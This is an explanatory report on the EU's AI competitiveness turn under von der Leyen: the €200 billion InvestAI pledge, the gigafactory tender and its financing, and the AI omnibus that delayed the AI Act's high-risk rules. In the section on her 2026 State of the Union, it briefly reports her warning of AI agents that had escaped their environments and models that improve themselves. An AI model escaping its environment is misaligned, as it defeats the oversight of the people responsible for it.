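# Ursula von der Leyen's InvestAI initiative and the European Union's turn toward AI competitiveness

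## Why did von der Leyen put competitiveness at the centre of EU AI policy?

InvestAI is a European Union initiative to mobilise €200 billion for artificial intelligence in Europe. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission since 2019, announced it at a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. In EU budget language, mobilising money means bringing about investment, most of it private, rather than spending the whole sum from EU funds. Von der Leyen intended €20 billion of the total for AI gigafactories, very large computing sites that would each hold about 100,000 advanced AI chips. The AI Continent Action Plan followed in April 2025, and in November the Commission proposed to delay and simplify parts of the AI Act, the EU's law on AI. Those changes became law in July 2026. These steps look like a change of direction for an institution best known, in AI, for regulating it.

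The Commission, the EU's executive body, runs EU programmes and has a near-monopoly on proposing EU laws. It cannot pass a law alone, because the European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, amend and adopt what it proposes. They also control the budget. A Commission president can set the agenda and choose which laws to draft or reopen, but she cannot order companies to invest, and on matters like education she can do little more than encourage national governments. These limits explain why so much of von der Leyen's AI programme consists of strategies, calls and proposals.

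The Commission proposed the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) in 2021, during von der Leyen's first term. It entered into force in August 2024, and its duties start in stages. A company's duties depend mostly on what its system is for. The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring. High-risk systems are those that help decide matters like hiring or credit, or that serve as a safety part of a regulated product such as a medical device. Companies may sell these systems, but they must first manage the risks, document the systems, check the quality of their data and make human oversight possible. Lighter transparency duties apply to chatbots, whose users must know they are talking to a machine, and to deepfakes, which need a label. Most other software, such as spam filters, carries almost no duties.

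General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, have separate rules because nobody can list in advance what people will use them for. Their developers must document them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models (by default, those trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations) must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

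### Draghi's diagnosis

In September 2023 von der Leyen asked Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and former prime minister of Italy, to study Europe's economic future. His report, *The Future of European Competitiveness*, appeared a year later and put the gap between EU and US output at a little over 15 per cent in 2002 and 30 per cent in 2023. Draghi attributed about 70 per cent of the gap in output per head to lower EU productivity, and the productivity problem largely to technology. Excluding the tech sector, he wrote, EU productivity had grown about as fast as American productivity over twenty years. Europe had mostly missed the gains of the internet. AI offered a second chance, but Europe was already falling behind. American developers had built about 70 per cent of the foundation models (large general-purpose models) released since 2017.

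Draghi called for an extra €750–800 billion of investment a year, or 4.4 to 4.7 per cent of EU GDP, to cover energy, defence and many other areas as well as AI. He also wanted lighter regulation. He reported that more than 60 per cent of EU companies saw regulation as an obstacle to investment, and counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology and over 270 regulators active in digital networks.

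Draghi's figures on regulation are weaker evidence than his figures on productivity, because a survey of what companies dislike does not measure what the rules cost them. His numbers make a good case that Europe has too little technology industry, but they cannot show that the AI Act is a reason for it. When he published his report, the Act had been in force for about a month and none of its duties yet applied.

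The Commission turned the report into a programme in January 2025 with the Competitiveness Compass, its economic roadmap for von der Leyen's second term. In it, the Commission promised to cut companies' administrative burden by at least 25 per cent, and by at least 35 per cent for small and medium-sized firms. It also announced the gigafactories, a preference for European suppliers when governments buy critical technologies, and a tool for coordinating investment among member states, all of which reappear in the Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025).

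Draghi wrote mainly about growth, but worry about dependence on the United States was also increasing. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a chip export rule that restricted what roughly half of Europe could do with American chips, as Laura Caroli notes in *The EU AI Continent Action Plan*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS. The two concerns suggest different policies. A government that cares about growth should push adoption, because a car plant gains productivity from a good AI model whoever made it, while a government that fears dependence wants European chips, data centres and models even where American ones are cheaper. Von der Leyen has never quite chosen between the two, and her emphasis has shifted from speech to speech.

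### The argument of the Paris speech

The Paris summit was the third in a series that began in Britain in 2023 as a meeting on AI safety. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, von der Leyen said that earlier summits had laid the groundwork for safety and that this one was for action.

Von der Leyen argued that "the AI race is far from over" because the most advanced AI keeps changing. She saw a much larger opportunity in applying AI, since most industries had barely begun to use it. She therefore wanted Europe to concentrate on industrial applications, where its manufacturers have their own data and know-how. She also counted cross-border cooperation and open-source software among Europe's strengths, and warned against chasing the strengths of others.

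Yet her largest new project was a set of gigafactories "to train very large models", as the leading American companies do. Speaking to European leaders and executives the day before, in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the European working meeting*, she had compared the gigafactories with American projects but said that access would be different. She wanted to follow the example of CERN, the particle physics laboratory in Geneva that many countries share, and make computing power a service open to all and no longer the monopoly of a few.

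This partly reconciles the two aims, since a hospital or start-up that cannot afford a large computer could use a shared one. But a company that adapts an existing model to its production line needs far fewer than 100,000 chips. Caroli adds in her CSIS analysis that European start-ups were already working on smaller models that cost a fraction as much to train, an approach that the Chinese company DeepSeek had made famous weeks before the summit.

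Von der Leyen discussed safety in two short passages of her Paris speech. In the first, she credited the earlier summits with a consensus that AI will be safe. In the second, she defended the AI Act mainly on commercial grounds, saying that it gives companies one set of safety rules for 450 million people in place of 27 national ones, that people need confidence in AI, and that "safety is in the interest of business". She immediately followed this with a promise to cut red tape. She didn't name a specific danger that the rules guard against or a specific rule that she would cut. She was far more concrete about speed, citing 12 AI factories set up in a few months and €10 billion going into them. She also mentioned that some people expected models to approach human reasoning within a year, and went on to call for acceleration, though a speaker at the earlier summits might have seen that forecast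 as a reason to slow down.

The business case for safety is reasonable but limited. A firm that sells in 27 countries gains from a single rulebook, and customers avoid products they distrust. But when a safeguard costs companies more than they gain from customers' trust, the business case provides no reason to keep it, even if the safeguard protects people who are not customers. Von der Leyen could therefore reopen the AI Act nine months later without contradicting anything she had said in Paris.

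### What the action plan has produced

The AI Continent Action Plan of 9 April 2025 is a communication, meaning a policy paper with no legal force, and much of it announces other papers. The Commission organised it into five pillars: computing, data, adoption, skills and simpler rules.

Computing has advanced furthest. AI factories are publicly funded centres built around European supercomputers, and they offer start-ups and researchers computing time, data and training. In an April 2025 plan, the European Commission counted 13 of them across 17 member states and two partner countries, and planned nine new supercomputers that would more than triple the AI capacity of the public network. A later Commission summary of the plan put the number of factories at 19. In February 2025, von der Leyen had described seven as "already up and running", but the April plan still scheduled their deployment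 for the second quarter.

The gigafactories are much further off. The Commission had promised an official call by the end of 2025. The tender did not close until 12 November 2026, and awards are due in early 2027, according to the *AI Continent Action Plan* tracker from Open Future, a European digital-policy organisation.

The same pillar includes the Cloud and AI Development Act, which is meant to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Permits for a data centre in Europe often take more than 48 months, according to the Commission, and builders struggle to find sites and electricity. The act would speed up permitting for projects that use energy and water efficiently, and provide secure European cloud capacity for the most sensitive uses. After several postponements, the Commission published its proposal on 3 June 2026 as part of a package on technological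 sovereignty. Parliament and the Council must still agree on it before it becomes law.

The Commission promised a Data Union Strategy to make more high-quality training data available, and Data Labs inside the AI factories to clean and pool data from sectors like health and energy. It published the strategy in November 2025. A project to pool language data from 17 member states had started before the action plan came out. The problem is partly legal, because hospitals and companies hold much of the valuable data under privacy and competition rules that a strategy paper does not change.

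The Paris argument was mainly about adoption, and only 13.5 per cent of EU companies used AI in 2024. The Commission responded in October 2025 with the Apply AI Strategy, a set of measures for particular industries and for public services. Open Future reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, used the launch to argue for a "Buy European AI" preference in public purchasing. A policy about using AI thus quickly came to concern who makes it. The European Digital Innovation Hubs, existing advice centres for small firms, took on AI as their main task.

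On 30 November 2026, Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, gave von der Leyen another AI adoption plan, covering key sectors of the economy. It proposes ten initiatives, each with a goal for 2030 and steps for the next twelve months, according to InternetUA's *У ЄС презентували план впровадження ШІ у шість сфер економіки* (2026). One is to raise Europe's share of the world's computing power to 15 per cent. Snabe warned that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the US and China, as Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) reports. The plan is not binding, according to The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026). Twenty-one months after the Paris summit, the Commission was still receiving advice on adoption, which von der Leyen had called Europe's proper focus.

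Skills is the pillar where Brussels has the least power, because education is a national responsibility and the EU can do little more than call on member states to act. The plan includes an AI Skills Academy and efforts to keep European researchers at home and attract foreign ones. Caroli reads the latter as an invitation to scientists thinking of leaving the United States. EUbusiness' *EU calls on states to equip citizens for the age of AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Council called on member states to equip citizens to use AI effectively and responsibly.

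The fifth pillar began modestly but later led to more legislative change than the others. Caroli compared the published plan with a leaked draft and found that an "opportunity to minimize the potential compliance burden" of the AI Act had been reduced to a "need to facilitate compliance". The pillar's concrete measures were a service desk to help companies find out which duties apply to them and a consultation on simplification. Seven months later, the Commission proposed the AI omnibus, an amending law best known for delaying the rules for high-risk systems.

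### How much of a turn it was

Much of this agenda had a long history. The Commission adopted its first AI strategy in April 2018, three years before it proposed the AI Act, and that strategy already covered investment, data, skills and adoption, with regulation as a possible addition. A 2020 white paper paired an "ecosystem of excellence" with an "ecosystem of trust". The AI factories date from January 2024. Von der Leyen's political guidelines of July 2024, her programme for a second term, included the Apply AI and Data Union strategies and a "CERN for AI". Caroli sets out this record in the CSIS analysis and concludes that the action plan sharpens and speeds up older ideas more than it adds new ones.

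Draghi's report came out two months after the guidelines, so it cannot have been the origin of the measures they list, although von der Leyen may well have known where his work was heading. The report did give her a diagnosis that made existing plans look urgent, and an authority to cite in support of cutting rules.

Before 2025 the Commission put about €1 billion a year into AI and hoped to draw total investment of up to €20 billion a year. Caroli calls InvestAI a marked shift from that, even though she finds far less new public money in it than the headline suggests. Open Future also sees a strategic shift, toward industrial competitiveness "alongside regulation". That wording fits April 2025 well, when the Commission was adding an industrial policy to the AI Act and still meant to apply the law on schedule, but it fits less well after November, when the Commission asked to postpone part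 of the law. The investment plans mostly continue an old policy with larger sums, and the Commission changed course more clearly on its own regulation.

### From "next year" to "pace the frontier"

Von der Leyen's sense of urgency rested partly on a forecast. In a budget speech in May 2025, she said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, people thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. *Scientists call on the President of the European Commission*, a notice of the protest that followed, quotes her as adding, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." In Paris, she had attributed a similar forecast to "some" instead of saying "we".

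On 10 November 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties published an open letter in which 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the statement. *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (MLex, 2025) reported their argument that the statement relied on technology executives' marketing rather than scientific evidence, and that such hype could drive harmful policy changes. According to *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025), the letter had more than 200 signatures a week later.

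The scientists had reason to ask for better evidence, because von der Leyen never defined "approach human reasoning" and company executives have an interest in predicting early dates. But AI advanced so fast in 2026 that her date now looks much more accurate than 2050.

Her annual State of the Union addresses show how her priorities changed. The EU treaties do not require this speech to Parliament, but the Commission uses it to review the past year and announce plans for the next, according to a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026). The dominant theme in September 2025 was dependence. "Europe is in a fight", she began in *2025 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, including a fight for its ability to decide its own destiny. She called European AI "crucial for our independence", as translated in heise online's *Resilience 2.0*. She announced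 no new AI initiatives in the speech, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants to capitalise on development of artificial intelligence*.

A year later she told Parliament that "We do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" and that Europe could still draw the greatest value from it by using it well. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) calls this a major shift from 2025. That is true of the September 2025 address, but it looks more like a return to her Paris speech, where she had already said that adoption should be Europe's focus.

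Von der Leyen's warnings about danger were the newer element in 2026. She spoke of hacking on an unprecedented level, AI agents that had escaped their environments and models that improve themselves. She called the AI Act a crucial part of the guardrails and proposed working with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on testing models. She also offered to bring the major AI laboratories together to discuss how public authorities could help them "pace the frontier", but gave no date and named no companies. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* that the phrase came from an essay published four days earlier by Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute complained to Soares and Jahangir that von der Leyen had copied Amodei's rhetoric "almost wholesale".

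In 2026 von der Leyen again relied on the word of AI executives, this time as a reason for caution. She argued that the chief executives of the most advanced companies say it is time to slow down on self-improving models, and that if they are clear, "then we should be too". The scientists had criticised her in 2025 for accepting executives' claims that AI was about to leap ahead.

Von der Leyen continued to stress competitiveness in her *State of the Union 2026 Address*, calling kickstarting the economy "our number one priority" and invoking "the logic of the Draghi and Letta reports". The Letta report is a 2024 study of the single market by Enrico Letta, who, like Draghi, is a former Italian prime minister. She credited the Commission's 12 simplification packages, across all areas of law, with cutting companies' administrative burden by around €17 billion a year, and asked national governments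 to stop adding their own requirements to EU rules.

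## How much of the €200 billion is real, and what has it paid for?

By December 2026 the EU had firmly committed about €1 billion to gigafactories but had paid none of it to any site because it had not yet chosen one. The rest of the €200 billion consisted mainly of private pledges, targets and sums that depend on a future EU budget. Public money has paid for AI factories, but the Commission launched that programme a year before InvestAI.

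### What the headline adds together

The EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of companies and investors, had pledged €150 billion, and von der Leyen said that InvestAI could "top up" this amount by €50 billion, for a total of €200 billion. The €20 billion for gigafactories is part of that total, probably of the public €50 billion. If so, *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (European Commission, 2025) describes no specific use for the other €30 billion.

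The venture capital firm General Catalyst leads the Champions Initiative, whose members include Airbus, Siemens and the chip-equipment maker ASML. According to *From Frameworks to Factories*, a study by Warso and Keseru (2026) for Open Future, the initiative had more than 110 members by May 2026, but neither they nor the Commission had published how they would distribute the money. Warso and Keseru also consider the pledge conditional, because the members urged the EU in a letter to suspend parts of the AI Act for two years. The letter shows what the companies wanted in return, though urging a delay is not quite the same as refusing to invest without one.

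It is also unclear which investments count toward the pledge, and participants decide for themselves what to report. ASML reportedly put €1.3 billion into the French AI developer Mistral in September 2025, but it might have done so without any initiative. Even if companies eventually report €150 billion, that total will not show how much investment InvestAI added.

The Commission planned a layered fund for the gigafactories, in which investors hold shares with different levels of risk and return. In a typical fund of this kind, the riskiest layer absorbs losses first. Suppose the EU puts €2 billion into the riskiest layer of a €10 billion fund and private investors supply the other €8 billion. If the fund loses €1.5 billion, the EU bears the whole loss. This protection can attract investors who would otherwise stay away, but it leaves the EU with the greatest risk.

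The Commission said its first contributions would come from existing programmes: Horizon Europe, which funds research; Digital Europe, which funds digital technology; and InvestEU, which guarantees loans and investments. It had little choice, because the EU's long-term budget was fixed until the end of 2027 and the Commission cannot raise money on its own. But moving money from a research programme to a gigafactory does not increase total funding for European technology. Caroli also points out in her CSIS analysis that the Commission had described a "limited appetite for risk" as an obstacle to attracting private money in this way.

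Warso and Keseru call the €200 billion a tenfold increase on the EU's ambition in 2018, but they are comparing a total with an annual figure. The 2018 aim was to reach €20 billion a year by the end of 2020 and hold it for a decade, which also adds up to €200 billion. The Commission's InvestAI announcement gave no end date, so it isn't possible to calculate an annual rate from it. The money would double the 2018 rate if it arrived over five years, but only match it if it took ten. The public contribution may still have grown, but the €200 billion total is not evidence of that.

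### What analysts could trace

Figures for AI funding often combine sums of very different certainty. A pledge is an investor's promise, which is usually unenforceable. A target, like the €200 billion, is the total the Commission hopes to reach. A guarantee is the EU's promise to cover part of an investor's losses if they occur. A budget commitment reserves public money for a purpose, and a payment transfers it. News reports blur these differences too. The Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) described €10 billion as funding on offer, although most of the EU's share depended on a budget it had not yet adopted.

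Caroli could find only €7 billion that the Commission and member states had already committed in April 2025. That money could go to the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), the EU body that funds supercomputers, but EuroHPC also supports research unrelated to AI factories.

Fourteen months later, Warso and Keseru counted €4.12 billion as legally committed towards the €200 billion. That is probably too high, since they also note that €4.12 billion is the ceiling for the EU's entire contribution to EuroHPC. The 2021 law set that ceiling at €3.08 billion. The increase of about €1 billion is close to what the EU has now set aside for gigafactories, though EuroHPC also received new tasks in quantum technology. Warso and Keseru found that, as of April 2026, the InvestAI fund had no final structure and had raised no private capital.

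The AI factories are the most tangible result of public spending so far. EuroHPC has deployed 12 supercomputers and is setting up the 19 factories, along with 13 smaller access points called antennas, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The Commission has called the €10 billion behind the factories the largest public investment in AI in the world, but Warso and Keseru describe the same sum as a target for 2021 to 2027 that includes private contributions and covers supercomputing in general. The Commission predicted that the €10 billion would attract more than ten times as much private investment, but gave no calculation in its announcement.

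Better accounting would settle some of these questions. In 2024 the European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending, advised the Commission to tag support for AI consistently across all programmes. The Commission refused because of the cost and administrative burden, and member states backed the Commission in November. Horizon Europe labels its research projects by topic, but the EU's regional funds have no code for AI. The European Investment Bank's project list can be searched for AI only by keyword, and some InvestEU records name the companies supported but not the amounts.

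The Commission made this decision before it announced InvestAI, so it was not hiding the initiative's results. But three months after member states endorsed the refusal, von der Leyen set a €200 billion target that the EU had no consistent way to measure. Private databases do not solve the problem because their counts differ. When Warso and Keseru searched for European AI companies founded since 2020, one database listed 8,036 and another 13,361.

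### From four sites to a tender for seven

In February 2025 the Commission planned four gigafactories, each with about four times as many chips as the AI factories it was then setting up. The number later rose to five. During 2025 the Commission invited companies to express interest, and von der Leyen called the response "overwhelming". The EU then raised the number to seven because of this interest, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. But expressing interest costs a company little and does not oblige it to build anything.

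On 4 December 2025 the Commission signed a memorandum with the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending institution, and the European Investment Fund, the bank's subsidiary for risk finance. The memorandum named all three as partners in financing the gigafactories but set no sums. In January 2026, Regulation 2026/150 provided the legal basis by adding gigafactories to EuroHPC's tasks. It allowed the EU and member states either to help pay for the computing equipment or to promise to buy computing time.

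EuroHPC opened the tender on 30 July 2026 in two lots. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website, gives the funding ceilings and compares each site's size with that of Europe's most powerful AI factory. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives the final minimum chip counts, which imply that this factory has about 25,000 chips.

| | Lot 1 | Lot 2 |
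|---|---|---|
| Sites | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Chips in the first phase | At least about 25,000 | Up to about 50,000 |
| Minimum chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU ceiling per site, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU ceiling per site, second phase | €400 million | €800 million |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

If all seven sites go ahead and receive the maximum, the EU will contribute €1 billion in the first phase and €4 billion in the second. Only the first billion comes from the current budget, but the rest depends on the long-term budget starting in 2028, which governments have not yet agreed. Member states must at least match the EU's share, and the Commission expects another €20 billion from private investors, which brings the total to the tender's headline figure of €30 billion.

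The first phase would therefore produce sites at most about twice as large as today's leading AI factory. The EU has not yet secured its share of the money to expand them to the size von der Leyen announced in Paris.

### Paying for computing time

EuroHPC chose advance purchases of computing time over construction grants. A grant would help a consortium pay for equipment during construction. Under the tender, private partners finance the site first, and the EU and member states promise to buy computing time once it opens. As anchor customers, they make the project easier to finance, because banks are more willing to lend to a consortium that already has a reliable buyer.

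The EU's purchases can equal at most 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment. Suppose that a consortium in Lot 2 buys €4 billion of equipment:

- The EU can commit up to 0.17 × €4 billion = €680 million.
- Member states must commit at least another €680 million.
- If they match the EU exactly, private partners carry €4 billion − €1.36 billion = €2.64 billion.

The private partners must still raise the whole €4 billion upfront. They recover €1.36 billion as they deliver computing time, and must earn the remaining €2.64 billion from other customers, plus the cost of buildings and financing. Only €200 million of the EU's €680 million would be firm, because the rest exceeds the ceiling for the first phase. In Lot 1, the EU could contribute at most €500 million to the same project.

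This arrangement protects taxpayers from paying for a site that never opens and gives public bodies computing time in return for their money. But it leaves private investors with most of the risk that construction runs late or customers fail to appear. It also delays the spending. Winning consortia have up to 18 months after signing contracts to start operating, so the EU may not buy its first computing time until 2028.

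Deutsche Telekom, one of the most likely bidders, does not think the promise is large enough. Its chief executive, Tim Höttges, said in November 2026 that companies had expected public buyers to guarantee 30 to 35 per cent of a site's use (Bernhard, *Ausverkauft*). Two shares of 17 per cent would provide roughly that, but Höttges said the percentage applied only to the computing part and amounted to at most 10 to 15 per cent overall. Operators would also have to reserve 60 per cent of their capacity for the public sector, leaving expensive chips idle when public bodies did not use them. Höttges said his investors could not finance the project on these terms. He has an interest in getting better terms, but the tender does leave most of the cost to private partners.

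### The bidders

Eighteen member states had signed the joint purchasing agreement by the summer, including France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain. The Netherlands, Belgium and Austria had not.

In October EuroHPC moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). That alone is weak evidence of poor demand, because companies often submit large bids at the last moment. On 5 November EuroHPC extended Lot 1 again, to 4 February 2027, because governments still needed time to complete their budget procedures and commit funds, as it explains in *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Lot 2 closed on 3 December, and no count of the bids had appeared by 5 December.

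Parts of Spain's AI gigafactory project were still unsettled shortly before bids were due. Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) reported in September that the project was far from meeting the EU's deadlines. It lists the telecoms company Telefónica, the builder ACS, the bank Santander and the Catalan government among the consortium's members. The authorities approved the sale of more than 132,000 square metres of land at Móra la Nova, in Catalonia, only about two weeks before the bidding deadline, according to Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d’IA* (2026).

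Spain and Portugal had committed €200 million for the first phase, and Spain another €50 million for the second, according to Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026). The €200 million equals the EU ceiling for a Lot 2 site. But because the EU cannot contribute more than member states do, Spain's €50 million would bring in at most €50 million of the €800 million available for the second phase. The two governments had not agreed on the project by late October. Portugal had been preparing a bid centred on the port of Sines, with up to €200 million of public money for computing time, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026).

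Nokia, the telecoms operator Telia, the battery maker Skeleton and the AI cloud companies Nscale and Verda formed a group on 16 November. They want to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden into one gigafactory but had not yet chosen the Swedish site, according to Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026). German contenders include Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the group that owns the Lidl supermarkets, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories* (2026). Another, the cloud provider Polarise (2026), announced in August that it intended to bid with partners.

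### Whether Europe needs sites this large

The Commission makes two arguments for gigafactories. The first is sovereignty, because the EU relies on other countries for more than 80 per cent of its key digital products, services and infrastructure. The second is access, which was the point of von der Leyen's comparison with CERN. Public purchases would reserve some computing time for users such as start-ups and universities.

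Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) questions whether European customers will need this much computing power. Bidders must show letters of intent or contracts from customers, but EuroHPC allows those customers to be large American cloud companies. These companies could run their own services inside a gigafactory without meeting all of its sovereignty conditions. A consortium that depends on a few such customers must present a plan with deadlines for attracting others.

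This is a serious problem for the sovereignty argument, because American cloud companies are the customers most able to make a gigafactory profitable, and Europe's dependence on them is one of the Commission's reasons for building it. The EU would still gain from the share guaranteed to public buyers, but if American companies took most of the rest, the gigafactory would mainly add to their capacity.

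Deutsche Telekom's AI computing site in Munich offers some evidence of European demand. The company opened it in February 2026, sold all its capacity within months and is now doubling the number of chips. Siemens and Daimler Truck are among the customers, and another Telekom executive said he could easily fill six or seven more floors. But the enlarged site will draw only 20 megawatts, while Höttges spoke of a gigafactory drawing hundreds. The Munich sales are therefore good evidence of demand for more sites of that size, but weaker evidence of demand for a gigafactory.

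Smaller AI models, which Caroli favours, could also reduce the need for gigafactories. The Commission has broadened its plans beyond training very large models, and the tender also covers adapting models and running them for users. Thousands of companies running small models could together fill a large site, but several smaller centres might serve them just as well. The tender partly allows for this by letting a consortium spread one gigafactory across several locations.

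The chips will be largely American (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*), and the Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure supplies. Consortia may buy some equipment from European start-ups, but they do not have to. Building on European soil gives the EU more control over who uses the computers and under which laws, but it cannot stop the US from restricting exports of the next generation of chips, as it tried to do in January 2025.

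The seven sites would also leave Europe behind the United States. SpaceX alone plans to spend more than $74 billion on two AI campuses in Arizona and Texas, according to *SpaceX pledges $74B for two AI campuses that face votes* (Sean, 2026). That is about €65 billion, more than twice the €30 billion that the EU hopes to see invested in all seven gigafactories. The Arizona campus would draw 6 gigawatts, 300 times as much as Telekom's enlarged site in Munich. SpaceX's figures are plans too, and both campuses still face public votes on 9 December. But the gap is so large that the gigafactories make more sense as a way to give European companies and researchers access to computing power than to match American capacity.

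## What did the AI omnibus delay or simplify, and why?

The AI omnibus postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, by 16 months for stand-alone systems such as hiring software and by a year for systems built into products. It also lightened several duties, took industrial machinery largely out of the Act and banned AI systems that make sexual deepfakes. The official reason for the delay was that technical standards were late, which was true but explains only part of what changed.

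### The end of the liability directive

The Commission gave up on the AI Liability Directive, a companion law to the AI Act, before it reopened the Act itself. It had proposed the directive in September 2022 to help people sue when AI harms them. A claimant usually has to prove that someone was at fault and that the fault caused the harm, which is difficult when the evidence is inside a company's software. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the fault caused the harm.

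The Commission listed the AI Liability Directive for withdrawal in its work programme of 11 February 2025, the day of von der Leyen's Paris speech. It saw "no foreseeable agreement" on the text and left open whether it would try another approach, Euronews (2025) reported. It formally decided to withdraw the proposal on 16 July and published the notice on 6 October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, argued that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across member states, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). Each country does write a directive into its own law, but without one, claimants depend on 27 national liability systems, which are hardly more uniform.

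US Vice President J. D. Vance also spoke in Paris on 11 February and complained of "excessive regulation" in Europe. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American opposition may have influenced the withdrawal, but adds that the proposal's future had not looked bright before the summit. The speech itself can hardly have been the cause, because the Commission takes more than a day to write a work programme, but earlier American pressure could have played a part. The proposal still had some support. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, Poland, which chaired the Council in early 2025, had wanted to keep working on it.

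### From a refusal to a proposal

On 3 July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, published a letter asking for a two-year pause on the AI Act's high-risk rules and its duties for general-purpose models. The general-purpose duties were due to start within weeks. The next day, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier ruled out any pause or grace period.

Draghi made a narrower request on 16 September, at a conference one year after his report. He thought the Act's first rules had taken effect without major trouble, but wanted to pause the high-risk stage until its drawbacks were better understood.

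The Commission proposed the omnibus two months later, on 19 November. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) lists three delays found through consultations: governments were slow to name supervisory authorities, too few bodies were ready to certify products, and the harmonised standards were not finished. The standards matter most to companies. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, for example, but doesn't specify how to measure it. A harmonised standard fills in such details, and authorities presume that a company that follows it complies with the law. Without a standard, the company has to interpret the Act on its own and risks getting it wrong.

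The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment. It called the amendments "technical in nature" and wrote that it had no policy options to compare in a meaningful way. The second claim is hard to accept, because a shorter delay was an obvious alternative. The Commission expected the changes to save between €297 million and €433 million, a small sum compared with the €17 billion a year that von der Leyen credits to all her simplification packages.

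### How Parliament and the Council fixed the dates

The Commission had proposed that the high-risk rules apply to stand-alone systems six months after it announced that standards or other support were ready, and to systems in products twelve months after the announcement. If it made no announcement, the rules would apply on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

The committee drafting the standards had indicated that the full set might not be ready before December 2026, according to MoFo's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law firm's analysis. If the Commission had confirmed the standards that month, the rules would have applied to stand-alone systems from June 2027, giving companies only six months' notice, and to products from December 2027. SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025) warned that this uncertainty could make the law more complex, the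 opposite of what the Commission intended.

Parliament and the Council dropped the link to standards and made the Commission's two latest possible start dates fixed. Companies can now plan, and the Commission no longer decides when the rules start. But the rules cannot start early. If the standards do arrive in December 2026, the rules will apply to stand-alone systems six months later than under the Commission's plan, and to products eight months later.

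Parliament and the Council settled their negotiating positions in March 2026. Talks broke down on 28 April, after about twelve hours, over how to assess AI built into regulated products, according to The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*. They reached agreement on 7 May. Parliament approved the law on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as reported in Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. In March, 569 members had voted in favour and only 23 had abstained. The Council approved the law on 29 June. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have started.

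| Rule | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for newer systems | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling users that they are talking to a chatbot; labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
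| National regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The marking duty requires companies to mark AI-generated images, sound, video and text so that machines can detect them. The Commission wanted to give existing systems until February 2027. Parliament's committees preferred November 2026, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, and the final compromise set the deadline at 2 December 2026. The law firm Steptoe points out that the omnibus did not delay the Act's earlier bans or the duties for general-purpose models.

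### What became simpler

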